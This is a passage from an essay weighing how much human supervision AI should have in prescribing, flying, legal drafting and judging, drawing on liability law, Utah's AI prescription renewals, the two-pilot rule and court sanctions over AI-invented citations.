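In the United States and England, a patient who sues a doctor usually has to show that the care fell below what a competent doctor would have provided, and that this caused the harm. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who use AI. Doctors who follow standard care are mostly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but they may have to pay damages if they follow unusual AI advice and harm the patient. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, at least until using it becomes part of standard care.

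If no doctor makes the decision, it is less clear whom a patient can sue. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to seek compensation, but the state gave up its own power to punish the company for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request. This protects the doctor from becoming a *moral crumple zone* but makes the name nearly meaningless.

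In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah's presentation to the medical board lists updated terms that "clarify liability". Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello notes in the same article that courts have hardly considered malpractice claims over AI. But John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". Insurance provides only part of the accountability, and it doesn't provide judgment or context.

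Federal law is another obstacle. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and states can't waive the agency's rules. The FDA told reporters that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, so for now the limits on AI prescribing may depend mostly on the patient's state.

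### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines have relied on automation for far longer than hospitals or courts. An autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey, and many airliners can land automatically in thick fog. Crews have also shrunk as the equipment improved. A long-distance crew in the 1950s might have included a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. By the 1980s manufacturers were building large airliners that needed only the two pilots, but US and European rules still require both.

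The second pilot is there partly to check the first. One pilot flies or manages the autopilot, while the other monitors the instruments, handles the radio and speaks up about mistakes. The workload can rise suddenly. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly by hand at high altitude. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The accident shows that automation needs capable people ready to take over, and that even two pilots in the cockpit aren't always enough.

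The second pilot also serves as a backup if the other is incapacitated. In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. For about ten minutes, the autopilot flew the plane with roughly 200 people on board and no conscious pilot at the controls. The captain then got back into the cockpit and landed in Madrid. The autopilot had flown the plane without trouble, but somebody still had to notice the emergency, choose an airport and land.

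Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. This would let airlines operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four. A study that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned and published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The problems it identified included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up, and toilet breaks. Flying with only one pilot on board would be even harder to justify.

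The finding was that single-pilot cruising had not been shown to be safe, not that it was dangerous. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot. Most courts that buy AI drafting tools have no comparable rule about cutting the time a judge spends on each file.

Regulators keep pilots, including the second one, because they expect them to prevent crashes, not because someone must be liable. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate a passenger's family for a death up to a limit of roughly $200,000, even if nobody was careless. Above that, it can avoid liability only by proving it wasn't at fault. The airline would be liable under the same rules if the plane had no pilots. The case for pilots could disappear if better automation proved safer, but there are other reasons to keep human judges.

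### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers read, research and draft much as a judge does before a ruling, but they don't decide the case. The opponent and the judge can both check what a lawyer files, but the lawyer has a duty to check it first. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates ChatGPT by decades and has no exception for software.

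In 2024 the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, issued an ethics opinion that applied the profession's general duties to AI. How much a lawyer has to check the AI's work depends on the tool and the task. She might only skim an AI summary of documents she already knows, but she has to look up every case in a brief. She also can't pass the responsibility to a junior colleague, a client or the company that sold her the tool.

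In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before judges. In one, a claim for about £90 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. The court warned that penalties could range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

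Penalties in the United States have also become harsher. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't working. She removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, which can suspend or disbar them.

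Fines alone may not make lawyers check the cases an AI tool cites. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and checking them takes 100 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The check costs $500. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip it if the chance of a $5,000 fine were below 10%. Losing a client or a licence costs far more, but lawyers who don't expect the tool to invent anything may not think about penalties at all.

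Lawyers' duty to verify AI output works well for citations but much less well for strategy. If a lawyer follows an AI system's advice to reject a settlement and then loses at trial, the client can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or the jury was unpredictable. This makes strategic advice almost as hard to check as a judge's ruling.

Lawyers are also easier to bypass than judges. Licensing rules restrict who may represent someone else, but they don't stop people from doing without a lawyer. A tenant can ask a chatbot to write her defence to an eviction and file it herself, without anyone's permission. She takes the risk of mistakes, although her landlord and the court may also have to deal with the results. But she can't get a judgment from the chatbot that her landlord has to obey.

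### Whether trials should decide how much supervision to keep

MASAI suggests a reason to expect doctors to lose some of their supervisory role before judges do. If a trial can show that patients do as well or better with less human checking, a health service has good evidence for reducing it. The service can also compare several levels of checking and restore the old level if results worsen. In custody disputes, a court could measure speed, cost and the number of appeals, but none of these would show whether AI chose the better home for the child. People who disagree about what is good for children would also disagree about the results of any trial of AI in these cases.

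An AI system might make excellent custody decisions without anyone being able to demonstrate it. A society that wants proof before it replaces a person would then keep judges longer than doctors because the proof is harder to get, even if AI is no worse at judging than at medicine.

Aviation shows that measurable outcomes aren't enough, though, because crashes are extremely rare. Suppose that fatal accidents occur once in every five million flights with two pilots. To be 95% confident that flights with one pilot at the controls were no more dangerous, regulators would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. That is four or five months of all the world's airline traffic, and no regulator would expose passengers to an unproven arrangement on that scale. MASAI could work with about 100,000 women because radiologists find several cancers in every thousand. Simulators can test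 a pilot's response to known emergencies, but they are less useful for ones nobody has imagined.

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from the courts. Germany's automated payment orders rely on the debtor's right to object and the possibility of getting the money back, not on a trial showing that the orders are correct. On this view, the level of supervision should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. Many small claims would then need less supervision than much of medicine, whatever trials can measure, because an order to pay $4,000 can be reversed, unlike a fatal bleed.

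A sceptic could add that supervision is less useful when the right answer is disputed. A radiologist who reviews an AI reading can find a tumour that the system missed, but a judge who reviews a draft custody ruling may have only a different opinion to offer. If nobody can tell which opinion is better, it is hard to claim that the judge is preventing errors. It also seems unfair to keep her because AI rulings haven't been shown to be good, when hers haven't either.

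Both points have merit, but payment orders are a weaker precedent than they appear, because the software handles only claims that nobody contests. Mistakes can also be reversed only if people notice them and have the means to fight them, and many victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme did not. Some rulings cause irreversible harm without physical injury, as when a parent wins custody on appeal after two years and cannot recover the lost time with the child.

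In a disputed case, a judge's main job is to choose between defensible answers and justify her choice to the person who loses, rather than to catch errors. That is a reason to keep human judges that a medical trial could neither confirm nor refute. Reading a mammogram involves no close equivalent, but some other medical decisions do. When a 90-year-old patient has to decide between a risky operation and a shorter life without it, a trial can estimate her chances, but it can't determine which risk she should take.

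The distinction therefore applies better to tasks than to professions.

| Task | Could a trial measure the harm? | Can a mistake be undone? | Human role so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a low-risk mammogram | Yes | Sometimes, if doctors find the cancer soon enough | One reader in place of two, in MASAI |
| Renewing a blood thinner | Yes, with enough patients | Not after a serious bleed | A doctor approved each renewal in Utah's first phase |
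| Flying the cruise with one pilot | Not realistically | No | Two pilots |
| Issuing an uncontested payment order | Partly, by checking a sample of debts | Usually | A judge, if the debtor objects |
| Deciding custody | No, because people dispute the goal | Only in part | A judge decides |

In deciding whether to relax supervision, a clinical trial is the better guide for mammograms, and a right to object is the better guide for payment orders. Custody decisions have no agreed measure of success, and the damage from a wrong one can't be reliably undone, so a court would have little basis for relaxing supervision. Evidence could make the most difference for blood thinner renewals. A large enough trial could show whether a doctor's approval prevents serious bleeds, but the agreement rates Utah has published so far can't show this.
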